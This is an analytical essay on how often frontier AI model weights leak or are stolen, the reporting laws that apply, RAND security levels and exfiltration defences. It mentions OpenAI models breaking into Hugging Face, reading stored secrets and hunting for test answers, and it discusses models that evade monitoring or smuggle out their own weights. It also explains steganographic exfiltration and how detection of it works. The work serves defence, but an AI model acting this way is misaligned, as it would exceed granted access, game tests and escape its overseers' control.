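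Intruders take credentials and source code so often partly because they are small and many people need them. Software can't run without credentials, so they sit in configuration files, logs and even emails. Microsoft said that the hackers had found secrets in the emails they stole and were trying to use those secrets. A frontier model's weights, by contrast, are very large files that few people need.

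That may be why nobody is known to have taken the weights of a frontier model, but these cases can't confirm it, because defences are only tested when somebody tries to get past them. The intruders whose aims are known were after something else: the Russians wanted to know what Microsoft had found out about them, the Discord group wanted to play with an unreleased model, OpenAI's models were looking for test answers, and the criminals at Fireworks wanted access to sell. None of them is known to have tried to take a frontier developer's weights and failed. Somebody may also have succeeded without the public hearing about it, since OpenAI kept quiet about the forum breach for over a year.

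Companies' own statements are the main evidence of what intruders reached, and the early ones have tended to be too optimistic. In January 2024, Microsoft had no evidence that the hackers had reached source code, but by March it knew they had. Fireworks first listed secrets, then added billing records, datasets and unfinished models within a month. OpenAI's July statement focused on Hugging Face, and the public didn't learn about the 956 secrets until August. I don't think these companies necessarily hid anything, because investigations take time and "no evidence" is often true when a company says it.

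Anthropic gave its assurance about its core systems in the first days of its investigation into Mythos, so it is weaker evidence than a full report would be. The same is true of any company's claim, made within days of a break-in, that its weights are safe.

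## How often do model weights leak?

Two of the counts above seem to conflict. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one permanent leak of a top model, and arguably a second, but Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public theft of weights as of December 2025.

Both can be right, because one counts leaks and the other thefts. A footnote in RAND's report points to news stories about LLaMA and Miqu, which both got out through copies that the developer had given to others. (RAND doesn't say which of the two is the arguable case. It is presumably Miqu, which was well behind GPT-4.)

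The line between a leak and a theft is not always clear, though. If the unknown person who posted LLaMA took the download link from a colleague's inbox, the leak could fairly be called a theft. The count includes only confirmed thefts, so it leaves out possibilities like this.

The break-in at NovelAI is harder to reconcile with a count of zero. But the finding appears in a passage about closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and NovelAI's did not. The record therefore supports the narrower claim that there has been no confirmed public theft of a *frontier* model's weights. The word "frontier" matters more after October 2026, when intruders reached customers' unfinished models at Fireworks.

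### Weights that outsiders hold

Developers that give out copies of their model weights have a poor record of preventing leaks. Stable Diffusion, LLaMA, SDXL 0.9 and Miqu all leaked after their developers gave copies to researchers, testers or customers. LLaMA leaked after about a week, and SDXL 0.9 within two or three weeks.

Two shared models did better. AlphaFold 3 has no known public leak. OPT-175B, a language model that Meta began sharing with researchers on request in May 2022, was not leaked or hacked by the start of 2023. In a 2022 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available*, 57 people had put the chance of a leak or hack by then at 1%.

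Two months after that question closed, LLaMA leaked under a similar arrangement. The forecasters may still have judged OPT-175B correctly, since people had less reason to want a copy of it than of LLaMA. At 16 bits per weight it takes up 350 gigabytes, far too much for a hobbyist's computer, and it came out before ChatGPT made ordinary people want their own language model. But anyone who applied the 1% estimate to every model Meta shared with researchers would have been badly wrong about LLaMA.

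Four of these six cases ended in a leak, but the true share is probably a good deal lower than two-thirds. People write about the arrangements that fail, and nobody keeps a list of the models that have stayed on customers' servers for years without leaking. The cases do support the conclusion that a developer who gives hundreds of people full copies of a model hobbyists want should expect it to leak soon.

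None of this is much evidence about how often weights leak from a company that keeps them to itself. A single leak rate for all models would make Meta's researcher programme look safer than it was, and OpenAI's servers look less secure than anyone has shown them to be. The rate would also change for reasons unrelated to security. If more developers let customers run models on their own machines, it would rise even if every company's defences stayed the same.

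### Weights that developers keep

There are no publicly known thefts of model weights from frontier developers that keep their weights private. How reassuring this is depends on how many of these companies had models that could have been stolen, and for how long.

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights…* is a play-money betting market on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose a theft of model weights before 2027. In 2026, one trader observed that none of the major labs had suffered a documented theft of weights in the market's two and a half years. No such theft has become public since, which extends the period to about three years. Excluding Meta, which was publishing the weights of its main models for much of that time, the starting point is about nine company-years without a publicly known theft.

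Suppose that thefts happen at random, at an average rate of λ per company per year. The chance of seeing none in *T* company-years is then

e^(−λT)

The chance of seeing no thefts falls to 5% when λT is about 3. It is lower still if the true rate is above 3/*T*, so statisticians call 3/*T* the 95% upper bound. For nine company-years, that bound is 3/9, or 0.33 thefts per company per year. At that rate, five companies would have a 1 − e^(−5 × 0.33) chance of at least one theft in a year, or about 81%.

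That is roughly the highest rate that a count of zero thefts doesn't rule out, not a forecast, and the true rate could be close to zero. When the count is zero, a common way to get a central estimate is to treat it as half an event. This gives 0.5/9, or about 0.06 thefts per company per year, and a 24% chance of at least one theft among five companies in a given year. With so little data, a different convention would give a noticeably different answer.

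Counting more companies would give a lower bound. Bengio and colleagues name eight that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Over three years, that makes 24 company-years. But some of these companies add little evidence. Mistral gives weights to customers, and several of the others have had no model at the frontier. If nobody tried to steal a weaker model, the fact that it wasn't stolen is little evidence of how well OpenAI would withstand an attack.

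The table shows both counts, and what happens to them if the public hears about only one theft in five.

| Companies counted | Company-years | Upper bound per company per year, if every theft becomes public | Chance of a theft among five companies in a year, at that bound | Upper bound if one theft in five becomes public | Chance of a theft among five companies in a year, at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
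| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | 9 | 0.33 | 81% | 1.67 | Over 99% |
| Eight signatories of the EU code | 24 | 0.13 | 46% | 0.63 | 96% |

The last two columns adjust the formula for thefts that never become public. If a fraction *p* of thefts becomes public, public thefts happen at a rate of *p*λ, and the upper bound on λ becomes 3/(*pT*). If only a fifth become public, the bound is five times as high. At 1.67 thefts a year, each of the three companies would lose a model about every seven months. There is no particular reason to believe this is happening, but we can't rule it out from the public record.

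The formula also assumes that thefts are independent and happen at a steady rate, and neither assumption is realistic. One intelligence service could target every leading company in one campaign, so thefts might come in clusters. The rate could also change, because the models of 2026 are far more valuable than those of 2023 and presumably attract more serious attackers, while companies have spent money on their defences. For these reasons, three quiet years are only weak evidence of how many thefts to expect in the next three.

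### Leaks are public and espionage is not

A leak of model weights to the general public is almost impossible to miss. The person who posted LLaMA wanted strangers to download it, and the torrent that spread the file also showed that it had leaked. Somebody could instead pass a model quietly to a friend, as may have happened with AlphaFold 3, and that kind of leak is easier to miss.

A spy, by contrast, wants the theft to stay secret. If the victim doesn't know, the spy can come back for the next model, and the spy's government avoids sanctions and embarrassment. The company won't find anything missing, because the thief has only made a copy and the original is still serving customers. A state that runs the copy on its own computers, for its own analysts, never has to show its outputs to outsiders.

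RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials who specialised in information security. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based on detected operations would systematically underestimate how often advanced attacks happen.

This evidence is second-hand, includes no numbers, and concerns state hacking in general, not attacks on AI companies. Outsiders can't check it. But it comes from people who have seen cases the public has not, so it would be strange to give the public record more weight than their account of what that record is missing.

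The one-in-five figure is invented, but modest failure rates would produce a similar one. The public learns of a theft only if the company notices an intrusion and establishes that the weights left its systems, and then either the company or someone else reveals it. If each of these three steps succeeds 60% of the time, the public learns of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of all thefts.

Each step has already gone wrong in other cases. Anthropic had not stopped the unauthorised use of Mythos after two weeks. Fireworks reported stolen secrets and only a month later reported access to unfinished models. OpenAI told its staff, but not the public, about the break-in at its internal forum.

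Secrets do come out, but it takes time. A newspaper revealed the forum break-in, and criminal charges revealed what Linwei Ding had taken from Google. A government might also accuse a rival of theft, or a disgruntled employee might talk. The public learned of the forum break-in more than a year after it happened, and RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders stay undiscovered for years.

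Delays in disclosure weaken the calculation even if every theft eventually becomes public. If disclosure takes two years, only thefts from before December 2024 would be public by now. Each of the three companies then has one useful year of data instead of three, and the upper bound rises from 0.33 to 1 theft per company per year.

### What forecasters have predicted

Forecasts could in principle fill some of this gap, because forecasters can consider factors that a count of past cases leaves out. So far, the forecasting questions that have resolved concern shared weights, where everyone can see the outcome.

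The 1% forecast on OPT-175B is one of these. In another, Manifold's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?*, traders put the chance of a leak at 11%. The market's description raised the possibility of a repeat of LLaMA, which had appeared on 4chan eight days after its restricted release. No public leak followed. Only six people had traded, and two correct answers to questions where "no" was the favourite do not show that anyone is good at predicting leaks.

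In May 2026, the market on the four large companies gave a much higher figure, a 41% chance that one of them would disclose a theft before the end of the year. The price was easy to move because only a few dozen people had taken part, and a single small bet shifted it by almost four percentage points.

The 41% price also looks too high. The market pays out only for a disclosed theft, so the clean public record is the right evidence to use. At the central guess of 0.06 thefts per company per year, four companies would have had about a 12% chance of a disclosed theft in the remaining seven months. At the upper bound, the chance would have been about 54%. A price of 41% makes sense only for someone who thinks the danger was rising quickly.

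Two traders who explained their bets put the odds lower, at 18% and about 25%. The second called the question a "triple hurdle", because an attack has to succeed, the attacker has to take the weights and not something else, and the company then has to announce it. That trader also cited the security forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast modelled a successful Chinese theft in early 2027, just after the market closes. As of early December 2026, none of the four companies was known to have disclosed anything that would settle the bet.

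In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"…*, 14 forecasters also gave a 7% chance that anyone would confirm, by the end of the year, that those models had taken any OpenAI weights. A person could agree with that forecast and still think a theft fairly likely, because a theft could go unconfirmed.

A longer-term Metaculus question, which appears in *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, covers the period to 2030. But it counts weights that are "stolen or leaked", so a leak by a careless customer would settle it just as a theft by a foreign intelligence service would. A more useful question would count only thefts and allow several years after the deadline for the evidence to come out.

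### Which thefts do companies have to report?

A law could improve the data by requiring companies to report thefts they would rather keep quiet. California and New York have passed laws on reporting AI incidents that mention stolen weights, but neither law would capture the most likely kind of theft by a government.

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

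Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model and runs it in a military laboratory. Under that clause, the developer has nothing to report unless the theft leads to an injury, and even then it may never find out that its model was involved. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of rules that apply only after harm occurs, because a developer may detect that the weights have left its systems, but the harm takes place on someone else's.

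The injury condition was a late addition, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. It has some merit, because "unauthorised access" is a broad term, and without a further test a company might have to file a report every time an employee opened the wrong folder. But the legislature could have solved that problem by requiring reports only when a copy of the weights had left the company's control.

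A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A little oddly, this means that a model that used deception to smuggle out its own weights could trigger a report, while a spy who took the same file would not.

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, went further. It required companies to report the theft, "inadvertent release" or escape of a frontier model's weights if the incident provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if that harm had not yet happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives the threshold for critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion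 dollars in damage. If a hostile state had stolen a model with dangerous hacking capabilities, the company would probably have had to report it.

That version never took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and that an amendment followed in January 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition, including the injury condition, but gives developers a stricter deadline of 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

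The European Union's code of practice looks more useful here. Under the EU's AI Act, developers mostly have to report only after harm occurs, but the code, which companies sign voluntarily, treats cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) gives the deadline for reporting one as five days, separate from the deadlines for deaths and for harm to health or property. A theft of weights should count as such a breach even if nobody gets hurt.

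Signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed, so the code covers all three companies in the count of nine company-years.

| Rule | Would it cover a theft with no known injury? | Deadline | Where the information goes |
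|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days | State office; anonymised annual summary from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Yes, if the theft raised the risk of critical harm | Never took effect | – |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No | 72 hours | State office; anonymised annual summary from January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |

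Few other countries would fill the gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents, and confirmed 78 cases where there was no such rule. Britain and Australia had two of these provisions each, although each had more than 40 provisions across the four areas of AI governance the study examined.

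Better reporting to governments would not automatically give the public better data. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and neither state's annual summary may include information that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a thief could learn from an announcement that the company has noticed the theft. But the summaries could still give a count of reported thefts. Under the current laws, a count of zero would mean only that no company had reported a theft that injured someone, so the public would learn almost nothing about espionage from it.

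A more useful rule would require companies to report any confirmed copying of a frontier model's weights confidentially, and have the government publish the number each year. This would fix only the last of three steps, in which a company notices a theft, identifies it as a theft of weights, and discloses it. If companies notice 60% of thefts and correctly identify 60% of those as thefts of weights, full reporting would raise the share of all thefts counted from 22% to 36%. For nine company-years without a reported theft, the upper bound on the theft rate would fall from about 1.5 per company per year to 0.9. To lower it much further, companies would have to get better at noticing when someone has copied their weights.

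## Could a determined state steal a leading model's weights?

A determined state could probably steal a leading model's weights if it made the theft one of its top priorities and was willing to spend years on it. No leading AI company has shown that it could stop such a theft, and in 2024 RAND concluded that the security needed to do so was "currently not possible". That doesn't mean such a theft has happened or will happen. A state's best hackers have plenty of other targets, and there are easier ways to catch up in AI.

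### Five kinds of attacker

A state's attack could involve a small agency trying stolen passwords or a thousand specialists working for years, and a defence that stops the first may be useless against the second. RAND therefore sorted attackers into five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop attackers in the class with the same number.

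| Attacker | What is behind one operation | Typical case | Some defences at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: multifactor login, a cloud provider's standard protections |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2: weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
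| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3: staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying; two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4: hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
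| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that matter most to the most capable states | SL5: a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The number of layers rises so fast because an attacker has to get through all of them. If an attacker had a 50% chance of beating each layer, the chance of beating two would be 25%, four about 6%, and eight about 0.4%. The 50% is invented, and the calculation holds only if the layers are independent. If one administrator had the keys to five of the eight layers, those five would count as one, leaving four.

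The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so an AI company should expect to meet OC4 far more often. Even SL4 would not make it safe from them, because RAND defines SL4 as likely to stop *most* such operations. Suppose it stops four out of five. A state that tries five times then has a 1 − 0.8⁵ chance of getting through at least once, or about 67%. (In reality the attempts would affect each other, since both sides learn from a failure.)

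### How RAND judged what attackers can do

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security. The others were six government national security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND compiled a list of 38 attack methods, in nine categories, from these interviews and published cases. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing employees' credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI; interception of data and access to isolated networks; physical entry; compromised suppliers; and the recruitment or coercion of people. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 methods on real systems.

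The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score roughly estimates how likely a single operation would be able to use the method successfully, allowing for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, asked for objections, and held workshops where they could debate them. The final scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average, and RAND rejected claims that known cases contradicted.

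The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, and they counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. A high score therefore does not mean that a state could steal Google's best model. But the scores cover only one operation at a time, and only methods the experts knew about. RAND thought it more prudent to assume that the scores understate the threat.

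The scores were mainly used to decide which defences belong at which level. Eight of the 38 attack methods scored 1 for criminals and insiders but higher for states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against these eight, even if the rest of its security is good.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weak attackers. They differed on spying, suppliers, physical entry, and what states can do in general. They agreed that nobody really knew much about attacks specific to AI.

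The experts disagreed most about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, the SL5 list is a well-informed guess about what would work. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible.

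*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split two years later, when it applied RAND's method to the theft of research ideas. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection, such as shielded rooms, was worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered it essential. The second group knows more about what states do, which is a reason to trust its judgement, but its members have also spent their careers in organisations that routinely pay for such protection.

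The experts agreed much more about insiders, whom they generally regarded as a major risk, and about confidential computing. This technique keeps data encrypted in memory so that even someone who controls the machine can't read it. The experts saw it as the best next step for protecting weights, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

(RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state. A company whose own government is willing to use its powers at home has a much harder problem.)

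### What it would take to reach SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that some of the necessary work could take years, without saying how many, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, who work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, give a target date in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company would make the slow preparations now so that it could switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

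The draft covers only the measures that need years of lead time, mainly buildings, chips and staff vetting. Its design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and part of a larger network with no internet connection. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave. Researchers and AI agents run their experiments in the rest of the network.

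The buildings follow the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. They are shielded against stray radio signals, contain no wireless devices, and have no windows unless a safety code requires one. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

A company could not run a public chatbot from such a place, because the public cannot reach anything on the network. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is worth more for its work inside the company than for what customers would pay. SL5 in this form would protect a model that a company keeps to itself, but not the copies that serve the public.

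It would also slow the company down. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this among the main open questions, because it depends on whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state. Another is whether engineers can find a way to reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model during training, which they can't do now.

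The staff problem is harder for a company to solve with money. The draft sorts employees into five levels, with interviews and close monitoring at the top. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest version of government vetting that a private company can manage, and they are not sure it is enough. A government could help by giving companies access to information about applicants, perhaps through classified contracts or a new law. It could also let them use encryption equipment that only the government and its contractors can currently get.

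Today's chips are not secure enough either. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and that makers of commercial chips don't promise their products will withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its suppliers now to build them.

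RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic. It argues that SL5 data centres for running finished models "can be built today with proven technologies". The data centres would use links that physically carry data in only one direction, and critical components that engineers have mathematically proved correct.

This revises the 2024 verdict, but only for a narrow purpose. Such a data centre would have fixed software and limited connections, and RAND recommends using it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It is still a plan, and RAND urges people to begin detailed design and prototyping. The building would also protect only the copy inside it. If the company that trained the model keeps another copy on an ordinary research cluster, a spy can target that one instead.

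*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to find the most useful next steps for companies and governments. A national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI scored highest for importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

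Notably, a group with so many security experts put deterrence above any measure for keeping thieves out. Gekker and colleagues write that AI companies face state threats that no company can handle alone, and a government can threaten consequences that a company can't. But a government can only punish a theft that somebody has noticed and traced to the right country, so deterrence depends on detection, which is weak.

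The rest of the list deserves some caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose that several of the recommendations could bring it business, and independent reviewers examined the paper with this in mind. The recommendation on deterrence is less suspect because Irregular does not sell deterrence.

### What companies promise, and what anyone has checked

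In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections called ASL-3. When it introduced them for its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic described the security measures as protecting the weights against non-state attackers. In May 2025, it also said the standard does not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced.

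Anthropic reasoned that the relevant danger was a large number of people getting help with chemical or biological weapons, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the model hardly changed that risk. This makes sense for terrorism, but it doesn't cover a rival state that wants the model for its own programmes.

Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for more dangerous models, which include those that could replace the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons and those that could automate AI research. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Its own commitment is to complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

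This is weaker than its earlier position. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has argued that if a careful company paused alone, it would only let careless ones take the lead. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one.

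The argument has some force, because SL4 would slow research. But a company's weights are no safer from a foreign intelligence service just because its competitors' weights are equally easy to steal.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to apply safeguards to one rated Critical even during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that a High rating triggers security controls but that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical one.

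In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the framework. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of seriousness than a promise. This pause was mostly about controlling OpenAI's own models, but Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences against a rogue model to overlap substantially with those against a state.

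The other three companies set out their positions in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for most dangerous capabilities and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework promised to protect high-risk models against theft, but for the most dangerous models only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical. xAI's Risk Management Framework described security strong enough to stop a motivated attacker who did not work for a state.

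No company promises SL5 in these documents. The documents describe what companies intend or believe about themselves, and outsiders have very little evidence to check those claims. Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review of its policy, but the reviewer will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

There may not yet be an agreed way to check AI companies' security. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked protocols for auditing it seventh in importance, and standards for the most demanding kind of test attack second in cost-effectiveness. They probably wouldn't have ranked them so high if good ones had already been in use. Until good ones are in use, incidents are the best evidence of companies' actual security practice. In a July 2026 incident, OpenAI's own models could read 956 of the company's stored secrets.

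### Why the size of the file helps

A remote thief has to send the weights out through the company's network. The transfer time in seconds is the file's size in bits divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
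| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years |

An intruder who needs two hours to copy out the weights could finish during a quiet night shift, but one who needs ninety-three days must stay hidden from the security team that whole time. Compressing the file first shortens the transfer.

A software limit is of little use against an intruder who has taken over the software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware that can't send data out of a weight enclave faster than the limit, whatever instructions it receives. This would work even if every other defence had failed and nobody had noticed the intruder. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures already include limits on outgoing bandwidth, but these may not be as strict as SL5 would require.

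The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. Text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 copies of a model each writing 50 tokens per second. That would suit a research team but not a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by keeping systems that transfer a lot of data inside the enclave.

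RAND's experts heatedly debated such limits in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The arithmetic suggests that much depends on which model they had in mind, since a strict limit is practical for a model with a few hundred users but unworkable for one that serves the public.

It also does not stop a person from copying the weights to a disk and carrying it out of the building. That is why the SL5 draft strongly emphasizes guards, locked rooms and never leaving anyone alone with the machines.

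### Looking for weights hidden in ordinary answers

A chatbot's servers have to send out a great deal of text, so an intruder who controls one could break the weights into tiny pieces and hide them in the answers to users, a technique called steganography. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a way to detect this by checking whether the model would have given those answers.

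A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then draws one using those probabilities. The draw looks random but depends on a starting number called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the user's prompt and the seed should get the same token by repeating the draw.

To hide data in the model's text, an intruder has to interfere with the random draw that picks each word. The server might write "big" to stand for a 0 and "large" to stand for a 1. Both words read naturally, so a filter that looks for strange text would miss the message. But if the server wrote "large" when the draw gave "big", a second, well-isolated computer can repeat the draw and find the mismatch. Too many mismatches suggest that something is wrong.

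Servers that haven't been compromised also produce some mismatches. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and when two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. The method therefore estimates how likely it is that rounding alone explains each token. An intruder who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the near-ties, which can't carry much.

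In a test on an open-weight Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by roughly the same length of time, six to seven months, so a model equally good at hacking might be free to download by the time the theft was complete.

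The check also takes fairly little computing power, because a computer can process a finished answer all at once, which is typically three to ten times as efficient as writing it token by token. Because the method flags anything unusual, it also detects ordinary software faults, which gives a company a commercial reason to install it.

There are several reasons not to rely on it too much. Rinberg and colleagues tested models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. The computer that does the checking must also be safe from the intruder. The paper is also inconsistent about false alarms, giving a rate below 1% in its summary but 0.01% in its list of results. The difference matters because a security team has to investigate each alarm and will learn to ignore a tool that raises too many false ones.

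The method also covers only one route for stealing weights. Rinberg and colleagues present it as a step from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5, to be used alongside other defences.

### Would a state go to the trouble?

Sceptics can point to the clean public record, but secret thefts would not show up in it. Their better argument is about cost.

An OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion, while developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions, so a state could spend more to steal a model than to make one. The theft would also take the state's best people away from other work, such as reading a rival's military plans. And the stolen model would lose value quickly, since a better one usually comes out within months.

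This argument is weaker than it seems. The $1 billion is an upper limit, and RAND notes that states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them much less than that. The hundreds of millions also understate the cost of producing the weights, because they leave out the experiments that come first. A state may also be unable to get enough advanced chips to train a frontier model, whatever it spends, while running a stolen one takes far fewer.

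But distillation is much cheaper than an OC5 operation. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting 13 million exchanges. If each contained 1,000 tokens, they would have cost about $130,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. A distilled model is not as good as the original, but distillation is quick and doesn't require a break-in.

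A state can also go after the ideas behind the models. These include new training methods, better ways of choosing data and tricks for running models more efficiently. They matter a great deal: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. DeepSeek offers an example of what good ideas are worth. According to public reports, its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power. (The often-quoted $5.6 million for V3 covers only the final run, not the research before it.)

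Stolen weights give a state one model that works immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model it builds later. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some ideas more valuable than any single model. But the state needs its own chips, data and engineers to use those ideas. A criminal gang could make some use of stolen weights, but almost none of a better way to train a trillion-parameter network.

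Ideas are also much harder to guard, because some can be explained in a few sentences, with nothing like the 93-day download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and found 44 ways to steal ideas, most of which also apply to weights. Six were new, mainly because people can pass on ideas by talking. Several were feasible even for OC1 amateurs, since they depend more on careless employees than on skilled attackers. The experts worried most about spies watching people or getting information through them, including from researchers who say too much at a conference or a party.

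A company can reduce the risk by telling each team only what it needs to know. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list of measures against the most capable states includes a ban on remote work, on-site living quarters and limits on travel. Few AI researchers seem likely to accept those conditions when a competitor would hire them the next day. Competitors can also acquire ideas by hiring researchers, which is usually legal.

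Most states would do better to distil a model that the public can already use, recruit people who worked on it and pick up what ideas they can than to steal its weights. Stealing the weights makes more sense when the developer has not released the model, because outsiders can't distil a model whose answers they never see. A model that does AI research inside a company could also be worth far more to a rival state than any chatbot. The company could put such a model on an isolated network with a one-megabit connection, if it were willing to let its own researchers work more slowly.

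## Does the prospect of state theft make access restrictions pointless?

If no AI company can keep a determined state out, it may seem odd to go to any trouble to keep a model from everybody else. The argument runs like this:

1. A determined state can take the weights of any model.
2. Once that state has them, restricting other people's access achieves nothing.
3. Restricting access is therefore pointless.

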